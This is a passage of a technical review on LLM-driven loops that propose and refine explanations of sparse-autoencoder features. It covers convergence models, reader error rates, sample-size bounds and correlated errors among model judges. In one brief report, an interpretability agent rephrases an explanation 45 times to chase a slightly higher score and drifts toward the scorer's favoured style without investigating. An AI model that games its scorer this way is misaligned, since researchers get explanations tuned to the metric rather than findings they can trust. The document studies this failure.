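The four stages take an expected 4/δ attempts in total, which is 8 for δ = 0.5 and about 13 for δ = 0.3. For any δ above zero, the process reaches "Verified" with probability 1.

The calculation is right, but its result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. δ has to be the same at every stage and in every attempt, however often the model has already failed. It also has to be above zero, so the model must be able to produce a provable program. The verifier's approval has to be final. The chain also has no path back to an earlier stage, so progress is never lost. But revising an explanation can easily lose progress, as in the second round of the *can't* example, where recall fell.

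Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 trials confirmed the bound and all reached verification. The trials were random draws from the model's own probability distributions and took a tenth of a second of computing time. They used no language model or verifier, so they confirm the arithmetic but not the assumptions. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift in real use, and suggest monitoring the recent success rate and resetting the context when it falls below 0.3.

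The paper states that the chance of needing more than *k* attempts is at most a constant times (1 − δ)<sup>k</sup>. This bound holds for one stage but not for four in a row, so it needs correcting before anyone uses it to set a time limit. With δ = 0.5, the paper's constant is at most 8, which would put the chance of needing more than 17 attempts below 0.0001, when the exact chance is about 0.006.

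Loops with formal verifiers seem to converge well in practice. In FORGE (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes control software for robots and revises it using feedback from three verifiers. All 15 runs on three programs ended in fully verified code, while none of 30 single-pass attempts did. When the researchers removed the verifiers' feedback and kept only the compiler's, every run failed verification. The programs were small, at about 220 to 620 lines, but the comparison shows that the verifiers' feedback mattered, not just the extra attempts.

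With a formal verifier, the loop also stops once a program passes, so no later revision can spoil it. A loop that refines feature explanations has no such stopping point. An explanation that is right about 95% of texts still has real counterexamples, so even a sound verifier can trigger a revision that makes it worse.

### Repairing and spoiling

A two-state model allows for this. Call an explanation good if it meets some fixed standard, such as precision and recall of at least 0.9. In each round, the loop repairs a bad explanation with probability *p* and spoils a good one with probability *q*. If *g<sub>t</sub>* is the share of good explanations after *t* rounds, then

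$$g_{t+1} = (1-q)\,g_t + p\,(1-g_t)$$

The share stops changing when as many explanations go bad as become good, which happens at

$$g^* = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

With *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, this is 80%, however long the loop runs. The distance from the limit shrinks by a factor of 1 − *p* − *q* each round, here one half:

| Good at the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
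| 0% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| 62% | 71% | 76% | 78% | 79% |
| 90% | 85% | 83% | 81% | 80% |

The middle row starts from the share of Delphi's explanations that passed Parkhamchuk and Payne's manual check. In the bottom row, the loop lowers the share of good explanations because it starts above the limit. Even at the limit, where the overall share stays constant, 8% of all explanations go bad in every round and another 8% become good, so which features end up with a good explanation depends partly on when the loop stops.

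If *q* is zero, the share of good explanations approaches 100%. With *p* still at 0.4 and every explanation bad at the start, 92% would be good after five rounds and over 99% after ten. The 4/δ model is optimistic because it also leaves out lost progress.

Several groups have applied the same model to language models that correct their own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, measured the two probabilities in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models on eight datasets. Changing the initial accuracy did not change the final accuracy. When an oracle protected correct answers from revision, accuracy rose towards 100%. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states to work out when further rounds help. In the equation above, further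 rounds help on average only while the current share is below *p*/(*p* + *q*).

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gets around a low limit by running many loops in parallel and taking a majority vote. With this method, a small model solved five of nine competition problems that it had failed to solve by voting on single attempts. The vote can work even when *q* is larger than *p*, because correct answers to a mathematics problem agree while wrong ones differ. Voting is less suited to explanations, because two correct ones may be worded differently and several wrong ones may share the same plausible mistake.

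The bug-fixing experiments suggest how high *q* can be. Wang-Lin and colleagues measured repair and damage in 16 settings, and damage was the more likely of the two in 15. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewriting whole files, and no randomness in its choice of words, the rates were as follows:

| Starting programs | Repair (*p*) | Damage (*q*) | Implied long-run share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
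| Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |

If the two-state model were exact, both rows would give the same limit. The limits probably differ because programs vary in how easy they are to repair or damage, and features surely vary too. These rates are also a poor guide to *q* in a feature loop, because the models were small and kept reporting bugs in correct programs without any evidence that something was wrong. A proposer that revises only after a measured counterexample should do less damage.

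### Choosing when to stop

The two-state model supports a small, fixed round budget. With *p* + *q* = 0.5, four rounds cover 94% of the distance to the limit, and later rounds mostly replace some errors with others. Similarly, InterpAgent, an agent that tests and revises explanations, made its gains in the first one or two rounds. To set the budget for a particular loop, researchers could run a one-round pilot on 100 features, judge the explanations before and after, and estimate *p* and *q* from the changes. A second round would show whether the rates stay roughly constant.

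The loop should also return the best explanation it has found, which may not be the last, since at least one agent ended with worse explanations than it had midway. Suppose every explanation starts out bad, and each round turns a bad explanation good with probability *p* = 0.4 and a good one bad with probability *q* = 0.1. After five rounds, 78% of features have a good explanation, but 92% have had one at some point. Keeping the best explanation would raise the final share from 78% to 92%, provided that a test can identify which explanation is best.

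That test needs fresh texts, which neither the finder nor the proposer has used. Stored counterexamples favour later drafts, because the proposer wrote those drafts to fit them. Even on fresh texts, the winner's score tends to overstate its accuracy. If five explanations are each correct on 80% of texts and err independently, the best score on 50 fresh texts will average about 87%. The loop can use one fresh set to choose the explanation, but it needs another to measure that explanation's accuracy.

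Some features' explanations won't settle within any reasonable budget, and the loop should flag those features. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful precedent, a system in which language models propose loop invariants and a formal tool checks them. The system reports "unknown" if the budget runs out before it finds a valid invariant. Its best configuration solved 431 of 499 problems, so only a minority were labelled "unknown".

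For features, three signs are worth recording:

- the finder still refutes the explanation in the last round;
- no draft passes the stored counterexamples;
- the loop returns to an earlier explanation.

Comparing which stored texts each draft covers is a better way to detect a return to an earlier explanation than comparing wording, because a language model may express the same explanation in new words. A flagged feature should keep its best explanation, along with the measured precision and recall, since a description that is usually right can still be useful. Researchers should also count flagged features in the loop's overall results, because leaving out the hardest cases would make the method look better than it is.

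## What it means when no counterexample is found

When a search finds no counterexample, the explanation may be right, or the verifier may be incomplete and have missed its faults. A verifier can also be unsound, meaning that it reports false counterexamples and makes the proposer revise explanations that didn't need it. Because the activation is measured, false counterexamples come mostly from the reader misjudging what the explanation predicts.

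Formal synthesis avoids both problems. Jha and Seshia assume that the oracle answers every query correctly. Polgreen and colleagues allow black-box oracles, but their algorithm accepts a program only when the answers so far prove it correct, whatever the black box would return on other inputs. Testing texts one by one can't prove a feature explanation correct, because the feature might behave differently on the next text. Researchers therefore have to estimate how often each kind of error occurs.

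### When the reader is wrong

Suppose an explanation is wrong about 2% of texts, and the reader misjudges 5% of texts at random. Coverage is a yes-or-no question, so each misjudgement reverses the result of the comparison. It creates a counterexample where the explanation was right and hides one where it was wrong. For 10,000 texts, the numbers are:

| | Texts | Counterexamples reported |
|---|---|---|
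| Explanation wrong | 200 | 190 |
| Explanation right | 9,800 | 490 |

Only 190 of the 680 reports are real:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.019}{0.068} \approx 0.28$$

This share falls as the explanation improves, because real counterexamples become rarer while the reader's errors don't. An unsound verifier is therefore most dangerous to good explanations. When the explanation is wrong about only 0.5% of texts, 9% of the reported counterexamples are real.

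On random text, the false reports would also push the proposer to keep narrowing the explanation, because nearly all of them are spurious false alarms. If a feature fires on one passage in 1,000, it fires on about 10 of 10,000 random passages. A 5% error rate then produces about 500 spurious false alarms and, on average, half a spurious miss. A real reader probably makes fewer mistakes on passages unrelated to the explanation, but the imbalance would remain.

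Real error rates can be higher or lower than the example's 5%. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured 13% for crowd workers who marked which images showed a clear concept such as a lizard. At that rate, only 12% of the reports in the example would be real. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini read explanations and predicted whether features would fire, and its answers matched people's 97.3% of the time. If every mismatch were the model's mistake, 42% of the reports would be real. But the correlation with human answers was only 0.74, perhaps because many of the matches were on texts where the answer was obviously no.

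*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) includes a related check, in which people examined 100 explanations that a judge model had scored zero. They attributed only 27% of the failures to mistakes by the model that wrote the explanations. They attributed 43.5% to poor reference labels, 18% to features that fire too rarely to describe, and 11% to the judge's errors. A refinement loop avoids the problem of poor labels because it compares explanations with activations instead.

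The cheapest remedy is the second reading described earlier, which only the reported texts need:

| Procedure | Extra readings | Real counterexamples kept | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0 | 190 | 28% |
| Majority of three readings of every text | 20,000 | 199 | 74% |
| Second reading of reported texts, independent errors | 680 | about 180 | 88% |
| Second reading of reported texts, half of the errors repeated | 680 | 185 | 43% |

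The bottom row shows why the second reading should come from a different model or a person. According to *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Laird proved in 1988 that a learner can overcome random label errors with more examples, as long as the errors are independent and affect fewer than half of the labels. But if a reader never counts "cant" as "can't", asking the same reader again won't help.

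Oikarinen and colleagues combine repeated answers using Bayes' rule, which also takes into account the starting probability that the concept is present. Suppose an explanation covers 1% of texts and each reader independently makes errors 13% of the time. After one "yes", the probability that the explanation covers the text is 6%. After two it is 31%, and after three it is only 75%. When an image model supplied the starting probability for each image, this method needed about a fifth as many ratings as the alternatives. With the same starting probability for every image, it did about as well as a majority vote.

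### What 300 clean texts show

Now suppose the reader makes no mistakes, and the explanation is wrong about a share ε of the texts in the domain *D*. One random text fails to reveal this with probability 1 − ε, and *n* independent random texts all fail with probability (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. To keep this below 5%, we need

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

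For ε = 1%, 299 random texts without a counterexample are enough to support an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. This means the test would pass an explanation with an error rate of 1% or more at most one time in 20. The probability that a particular explanation is good can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how many bad explanations the proposer writes.

Smaller tests support much weaker claims. *C²R* used 15 test samples per feature, and a perfect score on 15 random texts would rule out only error rates above 18%.

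The reader's errors complicate this test too. A reader with a 5% error rate would report about 15 counterexamples in 300 texts even if the explanation were perfect. A second, independent reading of those 15 would leave fewer than one false counterexample on average, and a person could check any that remain by hand. If some counterexamples are real, the researcher can still report an upper limit on the explanation's error rate, which would be about 2.6% for three in 300 texts.

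### Larger samples in later rounds

A refinement loop repeats this test after every revision, which gives bad explanations several chances to pass. A draft with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a test on 299 random texts. If five such drafts are each tested on 299 new random texts, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23%.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, gives a schedule that prevents this. Angluin studied learners that ask an oracle whether their current hypothesis is exactly right, and noted that a human expert may be unable to answer such a question reliably. Random sampling can replace the oracle if the sample grows with each round. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives the sample size for round *i* as

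$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right) \right\rceil$$

Here δ is the largest acceptable probability that the loop ever accepts an explanation with an error rate of ε or more. The schedule works by halving the risk in each round, as *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (2017) explains. A bad explanation passes round *i* with probability at most

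$$(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i} \le e^{-\varepsilon q_i} \le \frac{\delta}{2^i}$$

These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many rounds the loop runs. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the sample sizes are:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 369 | 439 | 508 | 577 | 647 | 993 |

Each round needs only about 69 more texts than the one before. If researchers set a limit of five rounds in advance, they can instead divide the risk equally and use 461 texts per round, which reduces the total from 2,540 to 2,305.

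The final explanation is then "probably approximately correct", but an example of Angluin's shows how weak this guarantee can be. The example is a version of the one-word class, with strings instead of words. If the target string never appears in the sample, the learner may output any other string it hasn't seen. This answer counts as approximately correct because both strings are rare, even though the learner has learned almost nothing about the target.

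### Rare features

If a feature fires on one passage in 10,000, the explanation "this feature never fires" is wrong about only 0.01% of passages and would pass a test on 300 random ones 97% of the time. An explanation that covers half of the firing passages misses one passage in 20,000. A random sample of 300 would include a miss 1.5% of the time, and about 60,000 passages would be needed for a 95% chance of finding one.

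Researchers therefore need to sample firing and silent passages separately. To support the claim that the explanation misses fewer than 1% of firing passages, they need about 300 firing passages, and the explanation must cover all of them. Finding that many requires running the model on three million random 32-token passages. That is 96 million tokens, nearly ten times Delphi's standard sample. A new sample of Delphi's size would contain about 31 firing passages. Even if the explanation covered all of them, it might miss up to 9% of firing passages in general.

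Silent passages are harder to test because there are 9,999 of them for every firing one. If the explanation covers none of 300 random silent passages, it probably covers fewer than 1% of all silent passages. Its precision could still be as low as 0.01, even if it covers every firing passage. The corresponding figure for the earlier feature, which fires on 0.1% of text, was 0.09.

For a precision of 0.9, the explanation can cover at most about one silent passage in 90,000. Showing this with random silent passages would take 270,000 readings without a false alarm. It is far more efficient to measure the feature on a random sample of the passages that the explanation covers. If the feature fires on all 29 passages in such a sample, this supports a precision of at least 0.9. However, a random sample of covered passages is hard to find. A keyword search or a small language model can narrow down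 the corpus, but any covered passages that it leaves out will go untested.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive the general rule. With probability 1 − δ, an estimate of precision or recall is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, where *n* counts only the relevant inputs. In the terms used here, these are the covered passages for precision and the firing passages for recall. At 95% confidence, 185 relevant passages give an estimate to within 0.1, and the rest of the sample doesn't help.

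Accuracy is a poor measure for features that rarely fire, but in Yan and colleagues' simulations it needed fewer samples than the other four measures to settle near its true value. Even a small test can therefore give a precise but uninformative accuracy score.

Importance sampling makes better use of a limited number of readings. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues mostly showed raters images that strongly activated the neuron and that a low-compute image model scored as likely to contain the concept. They then weighted the answers to correct for this selection. This took about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for similar accuracy.

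Some studies leave out rare features. *DLM-Scope* (2026) treats a feature as dead if it has fewer than 15 estimated activations in 5 million tokens. We can't use results from such a study to judge the explanations of rarer features.

### Texts that a model writes or chooses

These bounds don't apply to texts that a language model writes to break an explanation. The derivation requires independent random draws from *D*, and the model's texts aren't drawn that way. Suppose an explanation mentions only river banks, but the feature also fires on insurance. If the model never writes about insurance, even 10,000 texts without a counterexample are no evidence against that second meaning. At best, a long run without a counterexample supports a claim about the texts that this model tends to write.

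A finder that chooses texts from a fixed corpus can do better, because we can calculate how likely it was to choose each one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops a method for experiments that alter a model's internal activations, but the mathematics works for any score between 0 and 1. The method draws some tests from the original distribution and the rest from wherever failures seem likely. It then weights each result by the test's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture of the two sources.

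For example, suppose a corpus has 100,000 passages and the finder flags 1,000 of them as suspicious. Half of the draws come from the whole corpus and half from the suspicious passages. A suspicious passage is then about 50 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, so a counterexample there counts as 0.02 of an error, while one anywhere else counts as two errors. The weighted average estimates the error rate for the whole corpus, even though half of the draws target likely failures. This doesn't work for newly written text, because nobody knows how probable a new passage is in *D*.

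Targeted sampling is better for finding failures than for showing that there are few. In one of Asiaee's experiments with a simplified image classifier, confirming that it matched the original at least 90% of the time took 131 tests with the mixture and 64 with ordinary random sampling.

### Reused tests and early stopping

Once the proposer has revised an explanation to fit a test text or a stored counterexample, success on that text is no longer good evidence for the explanation. Showing the proposer only scores, not the texts, does not solve this problem, because the loop can still select drafts that happen to do well on that sample.

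A sample can still be reused if it is much larger. Yan and colleagues divide the acceptable risk δ by the number of candidates, so that the guarantee holds for all of them at once. For 40 candidates written in advance, the number of clean texts needed for an error rate below 1% rises from about 300 to 669. For the 10<sup>80</sup> possible 20-word explanations counted earlier, it rises to about 18,700. With that many random texts, the proposer could see them all and revise any number of times, as long as the reader judged each explanation consistently.

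Testing the final explanation on a fresh set takes far fewer texts, 299 chosen at random. If the explanation fails and the loop resumes, the next final test needs a larger sample of new texts, as in Angluin's schedule.

Stopping early causes a similar problem even if every text is new. A researcher who checks the error rate after 100, 500 and 1,000 texts, and stops when it looks low enough, has several chances to get a low rate by luck. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with probability 1 − δ. After 1,000 texts at 95% confidence, the simplest kind gives a margin of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size.

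Confidence sequences based on betting are often much narrower. To test whether an explanation is wrong about fewer than 1% of texts, start with a capital of 1 and draw random texts one at a time:

- If the explanation is right about the text, multiply the capital by 1.005.
- If the text is a counterexample, multiply the capital by 0.505.
- If the capital reaches 20, accept the explanation.

If the true error rate is 1% or more, this bet makes no profit on average, so the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore check the result after every text. Acceptance takes 601 texts if there are no counterexamples, and each counterexample adds about 137. After a revision, the capital returns to 1. The target should start at 40 in the first round and double each round to keep the total risk below 5%.

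Asiaee's version adjusts the size of the bet as results come in. In a test of whether 13 components of GPT-2 Small restored at least 90% of its behaviour on a simple language task, the betting method needed 102 runs, compared with 1,875 for the simpler sequence. Asiaee acknowledges that neither method guarantees that the score measures the right thing.

### Features that stay silent on similar text

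Explanations that pass ordinary tests can still have many false alarms, as a study of feature sensitivity from September 2025 shows. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether features fire on new texts that resemble their activating examples, without using any explanation:

1. They collected 15 short activating passages for each feature, of which 10 were the strongest and five came from the wider range of activations.
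2. GPT-4.1-mini read these passages and wrote 10 new texts with the same shared properties and about the same variety.
3. They ran the new texts through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share on which it fired.

They sampled 10,000 features from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 remained after filtering. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Chance explains little of this. If each feature fired on 90% of similar texts, only about one in 600 would fire on five or fewer out of 10, or about two of the 1,347.

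The new texts seem to be fair tests. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples. They rated 79% of the 62 "indistinguishable" from the examples and one "unrelated". They also rated 83% of real activating texts "indistinguishable". Some failures may be due to the position of the relevant words, because features failed to activate more often when those words came near the start of a text.

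An explanation that describes the activating passages will usually cover these new texts too, so each new text that doesn't activate the feature is probably a false positive for the explanation. About 6% of the high-scoring explanations could therefore be wrong about at least half of the texts that most resemble their examples. In early trials, adding an automatic description to GPT-4.1-mini's prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After looking at some examples, Tian and colleagues concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general.

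A more precise description may not always exist. If people can't distinguish the texts on which a feature fires from those on which it doesn't, the proposer may have no rule to find. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" doesn't fire because a more specific one, such as "algebra", fires instead. The proposer could then write "mathematics, except algebra", but a feature with many such gaps would need a long list of exceptions.

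The problem grows with the size of the autoencoder. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. These averages exclude features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when their passages were shortened. The two filters removed 51% of the features in the smaller autoencoders and 79% in the largest, so the study provides little evidence about rare features or features that depend on long context.

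## Shared blind spots when language models play both roles

If one model writes an explanation and then looks for its faults, it is likely to overlook the same things both times. A shared blind spot is a kind of error that two models, or two copies of one model, make together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Blind spots can enter a refinement loop when models choose which texts to try, interpret the explanation or score the result, although the models' agreement can't change a measured activation.

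The choice of texts matters because only measured activations can refute an explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u", which Delphi explained as "short substrings". They note that current models struggle to recognise character patterns from a handful of examples. A model with this weakness is unlikely to notice the pattern in the activating passages, and just as unlikely to try "menu" or "Peru" as a test.

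Language models can misread an explanation even when the activations are right. Suppose a feature fires on the word "shall" and the explanation is "formal statements". If the proposer and the reader both treat a sentence as formal only when it contains "shall", the explanation passes every test. A person reading it would wrongly expect the feature to fire on formal letters that don't contain the word.

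Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent gradually shifted to explanations in Delphi's style because the scorer rewarded them. On one feature, it rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row trying to get a 2% higher score, without investigating anything further.

The table shows each model's role in five loops. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built one of them, InterpAgent, to find features as well as explain them (*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*). The last row covers the search by Ma, Liang and colleagues that tested supposed reasoning features.

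| System | Proposes and revises | Writes test texts | Decides what the explanation covers | Scores the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | activations and an unnamed language model |
| DAFI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | activations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro; GPT-5.6-Sol re-scores some claims |
| InterpAgent | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet | the same model | the same model by default | activations, an embedding model and, by default, the same model |
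| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, against activations |
| Search for reasoning features | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | activation thresholds and Gemini 3 Pro |

In every row, the model that proposes the explanation also writes the texts meant to disprove it. Often no separate reader checks whether a text written to fit the explanation does fit it, and the loop assumes that it does. DAFI's second model re-scored only claims about a feature's outputs and function, so it did not check the explanations of what makes a feature fire.

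### What it costs to overlook the same cases

Software engineers ran into this problem when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the teams can still make the same mistakes even if they never communicate.

Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a checker, picked at random from all those who might do the job, overlooks case *x*. In a refinement loop, a case is one fault in an explanation. Two checkers picked independently both overlook *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all cases gives

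$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If each checker has a 20% chance of overlooking any given case, the variance across cases is zero and two checkers both overlook 4% of cases. If the average is still 20% but all the oversights fall on a quarter of the cases, each checker overlooks those cases 80% of the time, and two checkers both overlook 0.25 × 0.8² = 16% of all cases. Adding a third checker lowers this only to 12.8%, compared with 0.8% if their oversights were independent.

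The overlap in this calculation arises because some cases are hard for every model, not because the models copy each other. Using two models from unrelated companies therefore doesn't remove it.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. Over a million test inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

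The formula changes if the two checkers are of different kinds, with their own probabilities θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

If A's oversights all fall on one quarter of the cases and B's all fall on a different quarter, they never overlook the same case. This is better than independent oversights, which would sometimes coincide, so it makes sense to look for a checker that has different weaknesses as well as high accuracy.

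### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement was somewhat higher between models from the same company. Pairs of more accurate models also gave matching wrong answers more often, even across companies and architectures.

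Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show. They had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others, and every judge favoured models similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A scorer in a refinement loop might favour explanations from a similar proposer in the same way.

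Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used five open-weight models with two prompts each to judge which of two responses was better. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their correlation was 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were worth 1.4.

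Models with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models" with three ordinary language models on about 5,000 judgements that people had also made. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Where the decision model Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

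Some of this apparent overlap in errors may come from wrong labels. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and each judge is wrong on another 4% of items, independently of the others. Each judge would appear to be wrong about 8% of the time, and the correlation between judges' errors would be about 0.46, because judges that correctly disagreed with a wrong label would all be marked wrong on the same item. That isn't far below the 0.56 for the three strongest judges. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for how difficult each item was for open-weight judges barely changed the correlation between frontier judges, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the open-weight judges were right only about two thirds of the time, so their results are a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise acknowledge that human raters may have followed conventions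 that weren't given to the models.

None of these studies measured feature explanations. They show that language models often share errors when they answer questions and judge text, so models probably also share errors when they read explanations. The studies provide less evidence about which texts a model tries, because all the models received the same fixed items. Measured activations don't have ordinary labeling errors, so an experiment on counterexample finders could give a clearer answer than the benchmarks do.

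### A finder from another model family

The most obvious remedy is to take the finder from another company, and the evidence for it is weak. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

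$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The team used simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its hidden states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

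The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two checkers each overlook 20% of faults with a correlation of 0.36, they both overlook 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second checker that overlooks 15% of faults reduces it to 8.1%. It therefore makes sense to choose a finder primarily by how many faults it catches and secondarily by its model family.

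Two different companies' models may actually be the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection.

Differences in capability seem to reduce shared errors more than differences in provider. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, 0.40 among three Gemini models, and 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight one. Combining frontier and small models raised the number of effective judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone, because the weaker judges made more errors.

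That drawback applies much more to readers than to finders. A weak reader adds wrong judgements to the vote, but the loop measures the activation on every text a finder suggests, so a useless suggestion wastes only one run and one reading. A loop can therefore use a varied set of finders, including small models, while keeping the reading to models that do it well.

### Search without a language model

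The best way to avoid a language model's habits in choosing texts is to choose them without one. A program that lists the passages on which a feature fires can include passages no model would have thought of. For the feature that fires on a final "u", running the whole vocabulary through a template and sorting the tokens that make it fire by their last letter would make the pattern obvious.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that such searches produce usable material. They started DAFI from tokens that had activated the feature in a single short template, with no corpus examples. After refinement, its explanations scored 88.5% on a combined measure of texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature, compared with 91.4% when it started from Neuronpedia's examples. This shows that a loop can do nearly as well when it starts from tokens that weren't chosen by a language model, though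 the experiment didn't measure blind spots.

To find false alarms, the loop can use the similarity search that Ma and colleagues use to find close negatives. This avoids the habits of a model that looks for counterexamples, but the similarity measure has blind spots of its own, and the results are still affected by the habits of the model that reads the passages.

### Evidence the proposer lacked

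A second model given only the same information as the first is unlikely to catch what the first missed. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied the information given to language-model judges on seven benchmarks. On one benchmark, three judges checked claims without the source document and scored balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the source, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but no judge without the source came close to the worst judge with it.

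Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can also make answers worse. In an instruction-following task, a model's first answers met 84% of the constraints. This fell to 70% after the model revised them on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the constraints. Revising without feedback raised it to 87%, and revising from an exact list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%. A loop that returns measured activations is more like giving the model that list, whereas one in which a second model only comments on an explanation's wording is more like using the judge that couldn't see the constraints.

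For features, the extra evidence could be weaker activations, the results of a vocabulary search, or passages on which a neighbouring feature fires and this one doesn't. Such passages are particularly useful for finding exceptions caused by absorption, such as when a "mathematics" feature doesn't fire on algebra. *DECODE* (2026) points out that features with this problem look coherent in isolation, so evaluating one feature at a time doesn't detect it. Even checkers made by different companies will all miss the exceptions if they are given only the feature's own examples.

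The finder doesn't need to see all the material at once. Kumar and colleagues found that judges given only the most relevant 11% of a source still caught 98% of the errors they could find with the whole source. They also found that judges missed slightly more errors when the source was mixed in with ten irrelevant documents.

### Hiding the proposer's reasoning

The finder needs the explanation but not the proposer's argument for it. If the proposer writes that a feature must be about contractions because all ten examples contain one, a finder that reads this will probably test more contractions. The reader needs only the explanation and the text. DAFI similarly withheld the first model's scores and reasons from the second model.

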